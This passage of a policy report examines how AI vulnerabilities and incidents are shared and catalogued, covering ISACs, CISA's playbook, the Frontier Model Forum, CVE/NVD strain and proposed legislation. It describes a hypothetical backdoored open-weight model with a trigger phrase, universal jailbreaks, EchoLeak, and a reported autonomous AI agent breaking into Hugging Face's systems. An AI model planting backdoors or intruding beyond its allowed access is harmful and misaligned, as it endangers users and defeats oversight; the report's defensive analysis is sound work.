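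That arrangement would address much of IT-ISAC's objection, because a hospital could stay in its own centre and still receive the warning. The AI-ISAC's direct members would mainly be developers, cloud companies and the hubs that distribute models. IT-ISAC could host the team. The AI-ISAC's design matters more than whether it has its own name. If it only sent every hospital and bank a second stream of alerts, it would be worse than having no AI-ISAC.

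### Reporting AI incidents to CISA

Companies can report AI incidents to the government without an AI-ISAC. In January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for companies and agencies in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's main group for planning and sharing information with outside partners. Reporting under the playbook is voluntary. The playbook drew on two 2024 exercises in which participants practised responding to AI incidents.

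The playbook encourages partners to share malicious activity and trends they notice around AI systems, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For a specific incident or vulnerability, it provides a checklist of what to report: how the partner discovered the problem, which AI systems and models are affected, what technical traces the attacker left, what the consequences were and how the partner has responded. The partner can add a Traffic Light Protocol label to limit who sees the report.

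CISA's staff then check the information, combine it with what they already know and decide who needs it. They can remove details that identify the victim, warn other partners, work with the affected supplier on a response or publish an advisory. Much of the playbook's legal protection comes from the 2015 Act, so a partner that reports while the Act has lapsed takes more risk.

The checklist would suit EchoLeak, because the attack left an email and a record of web requests. It is less helpful when a model begins to behave strangely for no obvious reason. The company may not know whether it is dealing with an attack, and the most useful evidence could be repeated tests rather than a log file.

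CISA also needs staff to read the reports. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency had been sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on staff and funding cuts. In September, CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). CISA does not seem to have published how many AI reports it receives or how quickly it passes them on.

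### ANCHOR-CI and the body it replaced

Companies also advise the government on threats in private meetings. For almost 20 years they did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). American law normally requires an advisory committee to announce its meetings, keep public records and have a balanced membership. CIPAC was exempt from those rules, so companies could discuss their weaknesses with officials privately and at short notice.

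The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended its Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA official, says the closure left 16 sector councils without a legal way to give the government joint advice. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and some other groups continued, but none did the same job. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that many infrastructure operators also lost access to threat intelligence they relied on.

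In July 2026 DHS created the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and appoints its members. It has an initial term of two years, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. It keeps CIPAC's exemption from the rules on open meetings and can have four types of council:

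- **Sector councils** continue the work of the old ones for industries such as energy and water.
- **Cross-sector councils** deal with threats that affect several sectors.
- **Industry councils** bring together companies that do not fit neatly into one sector.
- **Regional councils** deal with risks in a particular part of the country.

The former official suggests that a cross-sector council could cover AI threats. That would give AI developers a place to meet with hospitals and power companies, which they lacked under the old system. An industry council for AI developers also seems possible. But CISA was still setting up the structure in September, and there is no sign that it has created either council.

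ANCHOR-CI would not replace an ISAC. Its councils discuss threats and make recommendations, which is useful for deciding what developers should report or how hospitals should test their assistants, but a bank with a malicious file on its servers can't wait for the next meeting. The former official also notes that the councils' exemption from open-meeting rules does not exempt their records from freedom of information requests, whereas information that companies share under the 2015 Act is separately protected from disclosure.

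### Sharing among AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, provides a more direct route between developers. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three types of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models would be an example.
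- **Threats** are attempts to gain access to a model, manipulate it or misuse it.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause serious harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

The third type has no counterpart in a normal ISAC. A new AI model might unexpectedly be able to help with weapons, which is not a concern with a new version of a web server. If one developer discovers this in testing, its competitors have reason to check their own models, even without an attack.

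An outside researcher who finds a shared flaw, such as a universal jailbreak, may have to persuade each company separately. The agreement also addresses this problem, because a member that finds or receives a universal jailbreak can warn the other members' security teams, who have the access they need to test and repair their own models. Whether the member may pass on a researcher's report still depends on the terms under which it received the report.

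The forum does not seem to have published how many warnings its members exchange, how quickly they respond or how often a warning leads to a repair. Tech Policy Press records that the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified at a House hearing on AI security in June 2026, where members of Congress could have asked for these figures. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, but they compared reporting systems, so they might have missed sharing through the forum's confidential exchange.

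Secrecy is partly justified, because a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The forum could still publish statistics, such as the number of warnings and the median time to a repair, without describing individual warnings. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether members actively share information under the agreement or rarely use it.

The forum's membership also limits who receives its warnings. Only companies at the frontier of AI development can join, which excludes hospitals that use their models and small companies that adapt open-weight models. A warning can therefore reach the people who fix the largest hosted models but miss everyone who runs a copy of another developer's model.

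### Who would hear about a poisoned model

In a hypothetical case, an attacker copies a popular open-weight model, plants a backdoor and uploads the result to a public hub such as Hugging Face under a convincing name. The model processes business documents normally, except that it marks any document containing a certain phrase as approved. A bank that uses the model to check loan applications notices some strange approvals, runs tests and finds the trigger phrase.

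The bank sends its ISAC the model's name, the file's hash and the trigger phrase, and labels the report amber. Other banks can now search their systems for the file. But only the hub can remove the file for everybody, and the amber label prevents the ISAC from forwarding the report to the hub. The bank would have to contact the hub itself or agree to a less restrictive label.

| Route | Who would probably hear | Who would probably not |
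|---|---|---|
| The bank's ISAC | Member banks | The hub, hospitals and small software companies |
| National Council of ISACs | Centres in other sectors, if the bank permits it | Organisations that belong to no centre |
| CISA's playbook | JCDC partners, and the public if CISA issues an advisory | Most small users, if it does not |
| ANCHOR-CI | Council members, at a later meeting | Anyone who needs to act that day |
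| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers, if one of them learns of it | The bank, the hub and other users |
| The hub | People who visit the model's page, and perhaps some who downloaded it | People who use a copy or a modified version |
| AI-ISAC | Nobody, until it exists | Everybody |

MITRE's incident-sharing scheme for ATLAS could also take an anonymous account of the attack, which would help participants recognise the technique.

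The hub could warn the most users if it kept download records and used them to send warnings. But the hub may itself have been attacked. EconoTimes reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems and accessed some internal datasets and service credentials. The reported damage did not include altered public models, but someone with the right credentials might be able to replace one. If the bank suspects this, it should tell CISA and the hub at the same time.

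An AI-ISAC would help most if the hub and the original model's developer were members. The AI-ISAC's analysts could check whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, search the hub for similar files and prepare a warning for every sector's centre. The bank could do some of this, but has little reason to once its own systems are safe.

Customers of a small software company are the most likely to miss every private warning. Suppose the company downloaded the poisoned model, fine-tuned it to read medical referrals and sold the product to clinics. The company does not belong to an ISAC, and the clinics do not know which model the product uses. Fine-tuning has also changed the file's hash, so a scan for the original hash would miss it.

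The bank should therefore prepare two reports. The full one, with the trigger phrase and the test results, would go to the hub, CISA and anyone else who can investigate. A public one would give the model's name, its hash and the dates it was available, and would advise people to stop using the model and anything built from it. A CVE ID would make the public report easier for security tools to find, if a CNA agreed to assign one. The software company would still need a record of which model it built its product from to know that the warning applied.

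## Whether the existing infrastructure can take the load

If a CNA gave the bank's poisoned model a CVE ID, the record would join a list that now receives roughly twice as many entries a year as it once did. Adding AI flaws to the existing lists makes sense only if the people who run those lists can process the new entries.

Most of the new records are for ordinary software bugs, many of them found with AI tools, but reports of AI flaws have to wait in the same queue.

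### How far the count has outrun the forecast

FIRST forecast 66,000 CVE records for 2026, and the total passed that number in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives two trackers' counts for mid-November.

| Period | CVE records | Counted or forecast by |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | CVE.ICU |
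| All of 2026 (forecast) | 66,000 | FIRST |
| 2026, up to 13 November | 100,222 | VulnCheck |
| 2026, up to 14 November | 97,664 | CVE.ICU |

At the average pace CVE.ICU has recorded so far, 2026 would end with about 112,000 records, 70 percent more than FIRST forecast. The forecast looked sound until the spring. NIST reported that first-quarter submissions were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, and a rise of that size over the whole year would have produced about 64,000 records. The pace then increased, and Google's researchers counted 10,740 disclosures in August, up from 5,045 in January (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

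Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase. That is plausible but hard to check. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that for more than half of CVEs, the official record doesn't name the finder, let alone the tool the finder used.

### What NIST no longer adds

NIST's analysts fell behind well before this year's surge. Their backlog of unprocessed records grew from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*. Yet they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. At that rate, they could enrich less than 40 percent of the records likely to appear in 2026.

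NIST therefore changed its policy on 15 April 2026. It now prioritises three groups of flaws: those in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, those in software the federal government uses, and those in "critical software". The last category comes from a 2021 executive order and includes operating systems, web browsers and security tools. Every other CVE still gets an entry in the NVD, but NIST marks it as lowest priority and does not schedule it for enrichment. Anyone can ask for an exception by email.

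NIST also set aside the unprocessed records from before March 2026 and stopped routinely scoring flaws that a CNA has already scored. Under this policy, EchoLeak would probably have only Microsoft's score and not NVD's lower one. That would avoid a confusing disagreement but remove an independent check on a supplier's rating of its own product.

The Commerce Department inspector general's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) concluded in May that NIST had not managed the database well enough to clear the backlog or keep up with submissions. The inspector general recommended a strategic plan, milestones for the backlog, less duplicate scoring and an easier way for outsiders to contribute, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST had until 25 July to submit an action plan.

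One concern about the new policy is that it leaves out most AI frameworks. The table applies NIST's three criteria to AI products with CVE records. Two of the records predate the policy, and apart from the first, the answers are judgements about who uses the product.

| Product and flaw | Would it get priority? |
|---|---|
| MONAI Label, path traversal | Yes, because CISA lists it as exploited |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | Probably, because federal agencies use Copilot |
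| GitLab, prompt injection | Probably, because federal agencies use GitLab |
| PyTorch, unsafe model loading | Unclear; government laboratories use it, but mostly as a component |
| Strands Agents Tools, consent check | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix, prompt injection | Probably not |

Six records are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that the concern is too broad. AI features in widely used business software should qualify, but specialised toolkits for building agents mostly will not. The MONAI Label case shows the weakness of relying on CISA's catalogue to catch the rest, because CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it.

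A record that NIST skips may still contain details from other sources. Amazon, for example, assigned a weakness type to the Strands flaw. The standard product name is harder to supply without NIST, so a company that uses an obscure agent toolkit may have to read the record to find out that it is affected.

### What people at the July forum reported

On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum about vulnerabilities found with AI. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered, and hundreds answered a live poll. They generally agreed that AI had increased their work, and several described a tenfold increase in reports. Automation had helped them draft records and reproduce flaws, but not enough to make up for the volume.

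According to the organisers' summary, the main bottleneck is triage, which means checking whether a report is true, whether someone has already sent it and whether it matters. Respondents said obviously bad AI-written reports were becoming rarer, but newer AI-written ones could be long, polished and still wrong, so they took more effort to reject. Some reports referred to files and functions that did not exist.

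The poll is only rough evidence. The organisers treated it as a beta test and planned a broader survey. Respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI and vulnerability reports, and 49 percent of them handled incoming reports, so they were especially likely to notice triage problems. A minority had seen no meaningful change. Still, open-source maintainers, NVIDIA, Broadcom and CISA all described similar difficulties in separate talks.

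Some CNAs act as a last resort for products that no other CNA covers. CISA's Daniel Larson said AI tools are now finding bugs in abandoned projects and in components with no clear owner. He said these CNAs have to decide with incomplete information, while suppliers who could help are too busy to answer. A poisoned dataset or a modified model from an anonymous account would go to the same CNAs, which would also have to judge it without the playbook that the programme's AI working group drafted.

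Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security disagreed with the general alarm in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". Gamblin argued that CVE exists to name flaws, so a longer list partly means that more organisations are finding and documenting flaws that were always there. Gamblin also argued that only a small fraction of flaws ever need urgent action, that talk of a "tsunami" leads managers to make poor decisions, and that exploitation and repair would be better measures than the number of records.

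Gamblin is right that the count of CVE records exaggerates the danger, although the danger does seem to have grown. According to Greig, Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace the year would end with about 210, a rise of two-thirds, while the number of CVE records more than doubled. VulnCheck, which uses a much broader definition of exploitation, says the exploited share of records has stayed at about 1.4 percent, which means the number of exploited flaws has grown as fast as the number of records.

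Gamblin's point also does little for the people doing triage. Somebody has to read a harmless report to learn that it is harmless.

### What the Glasswing study measured

Project Glasswing provides better evidence on both points. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better than public ones at finding software flaws. Mosk used the launch to estimate how such a model affects disclosures, repairs and attacks.

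The study compares 13 participants, including Anthropic, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. It measures how each group's monthly disclosures changed after the launch and treats the change among the Chinese firms as what would have happened to the participants without the model. The regression uses the logarithm of one plus each firm's monthly count, so the estimate of 0.784 means disclosures rose by about 120 percent (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). Each firm made roughly 36 more disclosures a month, on top of 29 before the launch.

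High-impact flaws increased even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The participants' own security teams went from about 4 credited finds per firm each month to 32. Mosk also repeated the comparison as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the groups were already diverging.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Chinese firms are smaller and disclose under stricter national rules. When Mosk compared the participants with 26 large firms outside China, the estimate fell to 0.339 (about 40 percent) and the statistical evidence weakened. That comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme and before disclosures peaked, so some of the drop is to be expected.

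Suppliers did not seem to get slower at fixing flaws. Mosk examined reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to suppliers, and ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which package software for users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix after publication.

This need not conflict with the forum's account, because the two describe different parts of the work. Mosk's measures of repair cover only flaws that suppliers fixed and disclosed, not those still waiting. The participants are also among the richest software companies in the world. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have a harder time, as VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from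 Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

VulnCheck also points out that Anthropic listed 37,966 findings by 2 November but only 217 fixes, and calls this a "staggering failure". The comparison is too harsh because, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the larger figure counts candidates produced by the model, of which outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. But 217 fixes would still be less than 4 percent of the confirmed flaws. Flaws have become much easier to find, but not to check or repair.

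Many AI frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, are open source. Some have large companies behind them and can probably cope with the load. A small agent toolkit with two maintainers would be in roughly the same position as the projects that complained at the forum, and NIST is also least likely to enrich the records of its flaws.

The pressure also spread to suppliers without access to Mythos, which had more reports to handle as outside researchers turned to their code. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the participants' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

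The findings on attackers are more encouraging. The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4 percent. The number of exploited flaws did not change in the comparison with large non-Chinese firms, so the additional disclosures did not lead to more attacks. But in late November attackers exploited a flaw that Anthropic's scanner had found in Drupal, a system for running websites, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it (Kovacs, 2026, *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*).

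Glasswing accounts for only a small share of recent disclosures. Mosk's estimate implies that it adds about 470 a month, or around 4 percent of the number Google counted in August. VulnCheck could credit only 442 CVEs to Anthropic itself in seven months.

### Letting AI companies assign IDs

AI companies that find flaws in bulk could simply send them all to existing CNAs. The programme is instead testing whether they can do more of the work themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets selected companies assign CVE IDs to flaws that they discover with their own models. They must follow the ordinary CNA rules and some additional ones:

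- A person must validate each flaw, and the company must have evidence that others can reproduce. The record must include a weakness type, a link to the product's repository or download, and the affected versions.
- The company may not assign an ID if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. If the supplier's policy names a different CNA, the company must work with that one unless restrictive terms make it impossible.
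- It must tell any other supplier that the supplier can choose a CNA. If no CNA has assigned an ID and published a record within 72 hours, the company may do so.
- It must check for duplicates and consult the supervising Root when it is unclear who should assign the ID.
- It must notify suppliers before going public, keep a documented disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws, and avoid exposing unpatched flaws where possible.
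- It should propose a fix or a mitigation when feasible, unless the supplier has said that it does not want one, and answer reasonable questions about alternatives.
- It must assess whether the flaw is likely to matter in practice, and may not assign an ID if the flaw affects only unsupported or unrealistic installations.
- If it publicly discloses a flaw that meets CVE's criteria, it should assign an ID and publish a record, however minor the flaw is.
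- It must take part in the programme's working group for researchers and help to pace disclosures.

The programme also recommends that companies use their models to suggest an SSVC decision for each flaw, and that they focus on widely used products, especially those with no CNA or an unresponsive supplier.

The 72-hour rule needs clarification. The existing 72-hour limit for CNAs applies to flaws that are already public, but in the pilot the flaw may still be secret. Taken alone, the rule would let an AI company publish an unfixed flaw because a volunteer was away for three days. The separate rule on disclosure should prevent this, but it sets no minimum embargo. It would be safer to let the company reserve an ID after 72 hours and publish the record only when a fix is ready or an agreed date arrives.

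The pilot will run for six months and end with a formal review of its results, risks, workload and value to people who use CVE records. The programme may then continue, change, expand, extend or end it. The rules set no numerical targets. Targets for the number of duplicates, rejected records and complaints from maintainers would be a good start.

The pilot could help with some AI vulnerabilities, although it does not change what counts as one. A participating company that finds a prompt injection vulnerability in a small firm's agent could give the vulnerability an ID within days, but the company could not do this for a flaw in a competitor's model if the competitor is a CNA. The requirement for reproducible evidence will also be harder to meet when an attack works only occasionally.

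### Plans for better data

CISA describes the CVE programme as moving from a "Growth Era", in which it recruited CNAs and published more records, to a "Quality Era". CISA introduced the idea in September 2025 and published a framework a year later. The framework covers governance, participation by the global software community, the systems that store and distribute the data, and the content of the records (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

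Experts mostly agreed with the aims but wanted something more concrete. Brian Fox of Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source software, said he would believe in the new era when the data improved. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said CISA could already measure many of the framework's suggested indicators but does not publish the results. Without current figures, outsiders could not tell whether quality was improving.

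Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on package URLs, made the criticism that matters most for AI. He said a large and growing share of new CVE records contain no machine-readable software identifier, and nothing in the framework would change that. When NIST added product names to most records, a CNA could leave them out without much harm, but now a record may never get one. Identifiers matter even more for models than for ordinary programs, because people copy and rename models so freely.

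NIST is considering larger changes to the NVD. In August 2026 it asked the public to answer 30 questions by 13 October about making the database "continuous, contextual, and automated", according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). In several of them, NIST asks whether existing identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient for an AI-driven environment, according to *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (ANSI, 2026). NIST is thinking mainly about AI as a tool for finding and managing flaws, but a naming scheme that can identify an exact revision of a model would cost little more to include now than to add later.

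The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, replied jointly with the Software Safety Institute. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE ecosystem. They are right to look beyond the NVD, because NIST would have less to add if CNAs supplied complete records. NIST does not appear to have announced what it will do with the replies.

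Automation could take over some of the enrichment, but talks at the July forum suggest it still needs supervision. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a score and do better when they answer each CVSS question separately. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact CWE type. Choosing the type for an AI flaw is likely to be even harder because the existing AI entries overlap so much.

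### Who keeps the list running

In April 2025, before the surge began, MITRE warned that its federal funding for CVE was about to expire. CISA extended the contract within hours, reportedly for 11 months. A CISA official later blamed the near-lapse on a brief delay during an internal contract review and said operations had continued without disruption, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

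That extension ended in March 2026. MITRE still runs the programme, which has not gained a second major source of money. CISA says it is committed to CVE "into the foreseeable future", but the length of the current arrangement does not appear to be public.

Some members of Congress want to give the CVE programme a firmer legal basis. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (Nextgov/FCW, June 2026) reported on an amendment to the annual defence bill that would formally place CVE under CISA, require a modernisation plan and create a 15-member board with seats for industry, researchers and foreign governments. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik welcomed legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt and, for instance, bring AI experts into its leadership.

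The amendment has not reached a vote. runZero (2026) says that on 29 June a House committee cleared it for debate, but the next day the House rejected the rules for the whole debate. Government Executive reports that the committee did not select it in July. Both accounts could be correct if the committee dropped the amendment when it drew up new rules. Even if the amendment became law, Congress would still have to provide the money.

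The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes an international catalogue that other governments would help to fund and run, with more open governance. CISA argues that the CVE programme should stay under its own leadership and that private owners would face conflicts of interest. The concern about conflicts of interest is a fair objection to a company running the list, but it does not apply to a group of governments. Europe already has about a fifth of the world's CNAs, and its cybersecurity agency wants to join CISA and MITRE at the top level of the programme.

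### Whether a separate AI registry would avoid the strain

Moving AI flaws elsewhere would barely reduce CVE's workload. If attacks on AI itself kept the 0.52 percent share that Maugeri found, they would account for about 580 of this year's 112,000 records. Even ten times as many would be only about 5 percent of the total, and the ordinary bugs causing the backlog would remain.

A separate registry would also face the problem the forum identified, because someone would have to decide whether each report was true, new and important. AI flaws often take more work to check than software vulnerabilities, and AI tools can write jailbreaks in bulk just as they can write bug reports. The registry would need people who understand both models and security, and would compete for them with AI developers, CNAs and NIST. A small registry might look more manageable at first, but only because it would receive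 few reports.

Maintainers could end up worse off. A developer who already receives reports of the same bug from several researchers might then also receive reports from two organisations, each with its own number and questions.

The best capacity argument for a separate registry is that it would not depend on the CVE contract. If that contract lapsed, a registry with its own funding could keep publishing warnings about models. But it would need a more reliable sponsor than CVE has, and a lapse in the CVE contract would still disrupt any of its records that relied on CVE IDs.

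The strain is therefore a good reason to change how the existing system handles AI flaws, but a weak reason to build a separate list. Assigning IDs scales fairly well because more than 530 CNAs share the work, but enrichment scales badly because most of it depended on one team at NIST. A CNA that assigns an ID to an AI flaw should also supply the weakness type, the score and an exact identifier for the software or model, because others might never add them. For flaws with no capable supplier, a small team of AI specialists could test the reports and complete the records. That team would cost money under any arrangement, but it could do this work without a new list.

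## Choosing between existing lists, a separate registry and a bridge

A list of flaws is useful only if it can describe the flaws people face and if the people who run the affected systems read it. The CVE list already has readers because scanners, government deadlines and company policies rely on its IDs. But it cannot describe everything that goes wrong with AI, since a jailbreak or a biased model may not count as a vulnerability. A separate registry could cover those flaws but would start with few readers. Most of the disagreement is about whether it is easier to widen what the CVE list covers or to get people to read a new registry.

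### The case for extending the existing lists

The argument for extending existing systems to AI predates ChatGPT. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a working paper from November 2021, Dempsey and Grotto of Stanford University warned that too many organisations adopting machine learning were "oblivious" to its vulnerabilities. They wanted the US government to apply its software vulnerability policies to AI, partly to make more organisations aware of the problem.

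Dempsey (2021) argues in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that existing policies should already cover AI models because they are software, and that separate AI policies would cut AI off from the people who manage other digital risks. But if a policy doesn't mention AI, many people will not realise that it applies. Dempsey and Grotto therefore proposed assuming that AI is covered and, for now, also naming it explicitly. For example, CISA could state that its directive requiring federal agencies to accept vulnerability reports includes AI systems.

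Their worry about silence was justified. Four years later, most of the suppliers that Piao and colleagues studied still had no disclosure policy, or had one that did not mention AI flaws. Suppliers that updated their policies tended to do so long after the problems had appeared in research papers and real incidents.

In July 2022 Stanford and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held a workshop on the same question for experts from industry, universities, law and government. Their 2023 report recommends that researchers and AI organisations "actively experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to cover AI vulnerabilities". It also advises security researchers to consult people who work on bias and robustness, which security processes were not designed to handle.

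CISA was more definite in 2023. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post on the agency's blog, Lai and Spring wrote that AI is simply a type of software and that its engineers must adopt vulnerability identifiers "like" CVE IDs. They did not say whether the CVE Program itself should issue them. They argued that protecting a model matters mainly once the ordinary software around it is secure, because an attacker who breaks into that software can change the model's output anyway. They accepted that some problems would remain, such as altered images that fool a classifier.

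These early sources are not fully independent, because some of the same people worked on them. Dempsey and Spring helped write the CSET report, and Spring had also co-written the 2020 thought experiment about giving CVE IDs to machine-learning flaws. But staff from MITRE, NVIDIA, Microsoft and DeepMind also helped write the CSET report, so interest in extension went beyond a few people.

The AI security consultancy StackAware called CISA's advice "pretty bad" in its podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* It objected that CVE already produces a lot of noise and that AI systems do not behave the same way each time. Both points are true, but they are weak arguments for a different list. An attack that works one time in 20 is equally hard to confirm whatever kind of ID it gets.

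In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks asked for a larger change. It wants the trusted frameworks, CVE in particular, to cover harmful objects such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets as well as vulnerabilities. This makes sense from a user's point of view, because a company that has downloaded a backdoored model needs a warning as much as one with a vulnerable web server. Palo Alto Networks also notes that attacks on models can stay hidden for a long time, so a warning may have to reach people months after they downloaded the file. A list that security teams already check every day is well suited to delivering such late warnings.

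The gap is smaller than Palo Alto Networks suggests, because CNAs can already assign an ID to a legitimate product that someone has altered to be malicious. But CVE leaves out models that were malicious from the start, and its rules don't cover datasets. Adding all malicious models would turn CVE partly into a catalogue of malware, and an attacker can upload a new malicious file much faster than a CNA can write a record. For ordinary software, the Open Source Security Foundation keeps a separate list of malicious packages with its own IDs, and a similar list could be kept for models.

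The best objection to extending the CVE list is that it would miss much of the harm that AI does. Piao and colleagues found that most real AI incidents involve content safety, whereas suppliers' disclosure policies and academic research concentrate on technical attacks. An extended CVE list would probably concentrate on them too. The CVE Program could widen its definition of a vulnerability to include harmful content, but that would make its IDs less useful. For example, a hospital security team that has to fix everything with a CVE ID cannot fix a chatbot's prejudiced answers by installing an update.

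### What Congress has proposed

Legislators have sought the benefits of extending the existing lists without forcing every flaw into them. In May 2024, U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. According to Duo's *Proposed Bill Would Create Reporting Database for AI Security Incidents*, the senators thought the NVD and CVE did not reflect how much AI can differ from traditional software.

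The bill would have given NIST and CISA 180 days to begin bringing AI vulnerabilities into the NVD and CVE "to the greatest extent practicable". The agencies would also have had to identify AI vulnerabilities that did not suit these lists and develop other processes for them. Within a year, NIST would have had to create a public database of AI incidents, based on voluntary reports.

In a statement published by Mark Warner's office (2024), IBM urged Congress to fund the existing mechanisms adequately. That was good advice, since the NVD's backlog was already growing. The bill never became law, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct in its entry *Secure A.I. Act*.

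Warner introduced a successor in July 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It keeps the same combination of extended lists, separate processes for whatever does not fit and a public incident database. Several of the details have changed:

- **Vulnerabilities:** The definition now mentions model theft and attacks that get around a system's safety or alignment mechanisms. But a flaw must still let someone undermine confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text might not qualify.
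- **Safety incidents:** The 2024 bill included psychological harm. The new one requires a "material" increase in the danger to life, health, property or the environment. Unfair hiring decisions would be hard to fit into either definition.
- **Publication:** NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. This could catch errors, but it could also cause delays, and the bill sets no deadline for the developer to respond.

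The new bill's fate depends on a more controversial provision. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, suggests that the central proposal may be a requirement to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. Senators who dislike that requirement could block the whole bill.

The House has moved from extending existing lists towards leaving the choice of approach to NIST. A 2024 bill by Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues would have told NIST to update the NVD's definitions and processes for AI. It passed a committee that September, according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024). In 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte included the bill in a larger package, the American Leadership in AI Act, according to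 *Ross Bill Included in Bipartisan Proposal to Advance American Leadership in AI*, a statement from Ross's office.

Ross's newer proposal, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would let NIST either set up a national database of AI flaws or modify an existing one. It defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even without an attacker or harm. This definition is broad enough to cover jailbreaks and bias. NIST would also have to consider whether the database can exchange information with existing systems, and could ask a university or research institution to run it.

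The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would give NIST three years to report on its work and authorises no money for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that, at the same meeting, the committee postponed deciding how much to increase funding for NIST's AI centre. If NIST had to pay for the database from its current budget, modifying the NVD would probably look cheaper, even though the NVD is already short of staff.

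### The case for a separate registry

Fazelnia and colleagues want an Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Database that works like the NVD but covers only AI. Approved numbering authorities would assign "AI-CVE" IDs, and each record would have 15 fields, including the model's details, the root cause and the recommended mitigation. They argue mainly that CVE, CWE and the NVD were designed for fixed code, so they cannot properly record flaws that come from training data or from a model's changing behaviour.

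The proposal includes a separate list of weakness types, AI-CWE, with four classes: poor checks on incoming samples, weak filtering of data, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can disturb, and missing privacy safeguards. The last class is hardly specific to AI, since it includes poor encryption and access control. The proposal's sample entry, "Inadequate Input Filtering", covers inputs subtly altered to fool a model. CWE-1039 already covers much of this, but the sample lists no related entries, so a developer would have to search both lists and work out the overlap.

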